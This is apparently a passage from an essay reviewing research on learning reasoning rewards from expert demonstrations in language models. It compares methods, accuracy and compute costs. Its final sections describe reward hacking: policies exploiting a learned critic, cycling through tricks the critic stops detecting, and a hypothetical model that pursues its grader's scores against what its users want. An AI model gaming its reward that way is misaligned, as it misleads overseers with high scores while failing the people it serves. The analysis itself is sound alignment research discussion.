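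In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) use demonstrations that include the expert's reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic to score reasoning token by token and uses the scores as rewards. If the critic only had to tell expert text from model text, it could succeed by recognising the expert's style. To prevent this, they also count the model's own reasoning as good if it reaches the expert's final answer. The bad examples are model reasoning that reaches a different answer and expert reasoning with errors inserted.

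Fanconi and colleagues tried three models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad set of academic questions. The best version of R-AIRL beat copying the expert's reasoning in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 85.8% accuracy with R-AIRL and 70.1% with copying. Both methods stayed below 5% on the much harder AIME competition problems.

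The learned reward could also be used to locate mistakes in reasoning. Fanconi and colleagues changed one number or operator in a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best model, 81% of these drops came within seven tokens of the change, compared with about 33% by chance. The rewards also carried over between subjects. When a critic trained on one subject chose among 16 answers in another, accuracy improved in every combination they tried. This is a mild form of transfer, since the task was still to answer exam-style questions.

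R-AIRL uses no external verifier, but it compares the final answer with the expert's, which is a large part of what a verifier does. In a test with a smaller Qwen model, accuracy was 56% with this comparison and 31% without it. The comparison would be unavailable for open-ended work, where two good answers rarely match.

### Whether reinforcement learning budgets cover the cost

Sun and van der Schaar name the demand for computing power as one of the main obstacles to applying reinforcement learning to more language tasks, and consider it prohibitive for much open research. But companies that build reasoning models already use reinforcement learning on a large scale. For them, the relevant question is how much more computation they need to infer the reward as well.

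Cai and colleagues compared the time per training step with RARO and with a verifier on identical hardware. A step took 310 seconds with RARO and 270 with a verifier on Countdown, and 330 and 250 seconds on DeepMath, so inferring the reward added 15% and 32%. The increase is modest because one model acts as both policy and critic, and a single update trains both. RARO also needed more steps to reach the same accuracy, since the critic has to learn before its judgements are useful. It still took more hardware than copying the demonstrations, which used 8 processors, while RARO used 16 for the smaller models and 32 for the 7-billion-parameter one. R-AIRL used only four processors, with compressed models.

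A company that would run reinforcement learning anyway can therefore afford to infer a reward, at least for tasks of this size. RARO and R-AIRL change the reward and the policy together, so the inner loop becomes part of that training run.

I doubt that this settles the matter for value learning. The reasoning in Cai and colleagues' experiments was at most 2,048 tokens during training. If a task takes an agent several hours, every practice run takes several hours of computation, and the critic then has to process the result. One joint training run also produces only a single policy, which is not enough for the kind of machine Russell proposes, one that stays uncertain among many rewards.

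Joint training may not even produce a single reward. Cai and colleagues note that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training, and that they could not extract a compact, stable set of criteria from it. The training mainly produces a better policy. Malomgré and Simoens object on safety grounds that a reward tied to one policy's training is hard to inspect, correct or reuse for the next model, so the work of alignment has to start again each time.

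### Optimising hard against a learned reward

An inferred reward is an estimate, and a policy that searches widely for high scores will tend to find its errors. Suppose all the answers to a question are equally good, and the learned reward differs from the true one by random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 10 answers will score about 1.5 above average, and the best-scoring of 10,000 about 3.9 above average, and all of that apparent improvement is error. In practice, answers differ in quality and some of the gain is real, but more search still selects more strongly for errors.

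Fanconi and colleagues observed this in training. In some runs the learned reward went up while accuracy on held-out questions did not, especially when the critic scored every token. Token-by-token rewards are the best for locating a mistake, but they can be the worst to optimise because they give the policy more errors to exploit than a single score at the end. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B reached 38.4% when trained on token-by-token rewards, compared with 70.1% when trained to copy demonstrations.

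When Cai and colleagues trained RARO's critic only on the latest answers, the policy cycled through a set of tricks, returning to old ones after the critic had stopped detecting them. After about 300 steps the critic's performance fluctuated widely, and it eventually labeled everything a tie. They fixed this by drawing half of the critic's examples from a store of all past answers. Even then, rewards in the poetry task rose and fell repeatedly during training.

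The fix works because the critic keeps learning while the policy trains. This is an argument against freezing the reward before optimising it, although a frozen reward has the advantage that people can examine it. Malomgré and Simoens propose a way to correct errors in the reward while keeping that advantage. Automated attackers would search the reward function for situations that it scores too highly, experts would review and correct the flaws, and further tests would check that each correction had not caused new problems. Malomgré and Simoens have not shown that such a search would find the same errors as a policy in training.

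All of these failures lowered scores that the researchers could measure. A failure would be harder to detect if a model learned what its grader rewarded and pursued that even where its users wanted something else, because its scores could stay high.

An inferred reward would not remove this problem. If training made a model aim for high scores from its grader, replacing a hand-written grader with an inferred reward would only change what the model tried to satisfy. The model would have a reason to seek out cases where the inferred reward differs from what people really want, and asking permission would help it only if the grader rewarded asking.

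None of this work tests ambitious value learning. Google's researchers measured agreement with routes that people had already driven, and the language model researchers measured correct answers, overlap with reference texts or evaluations by another model. Each learner had a narrow task and a score that someone could check, and nobody relied on the inferred reward to determine what people want outside that task. Google's reward function can rank the existing roads through Nottingham, but it has no term for whether the city should build another one.
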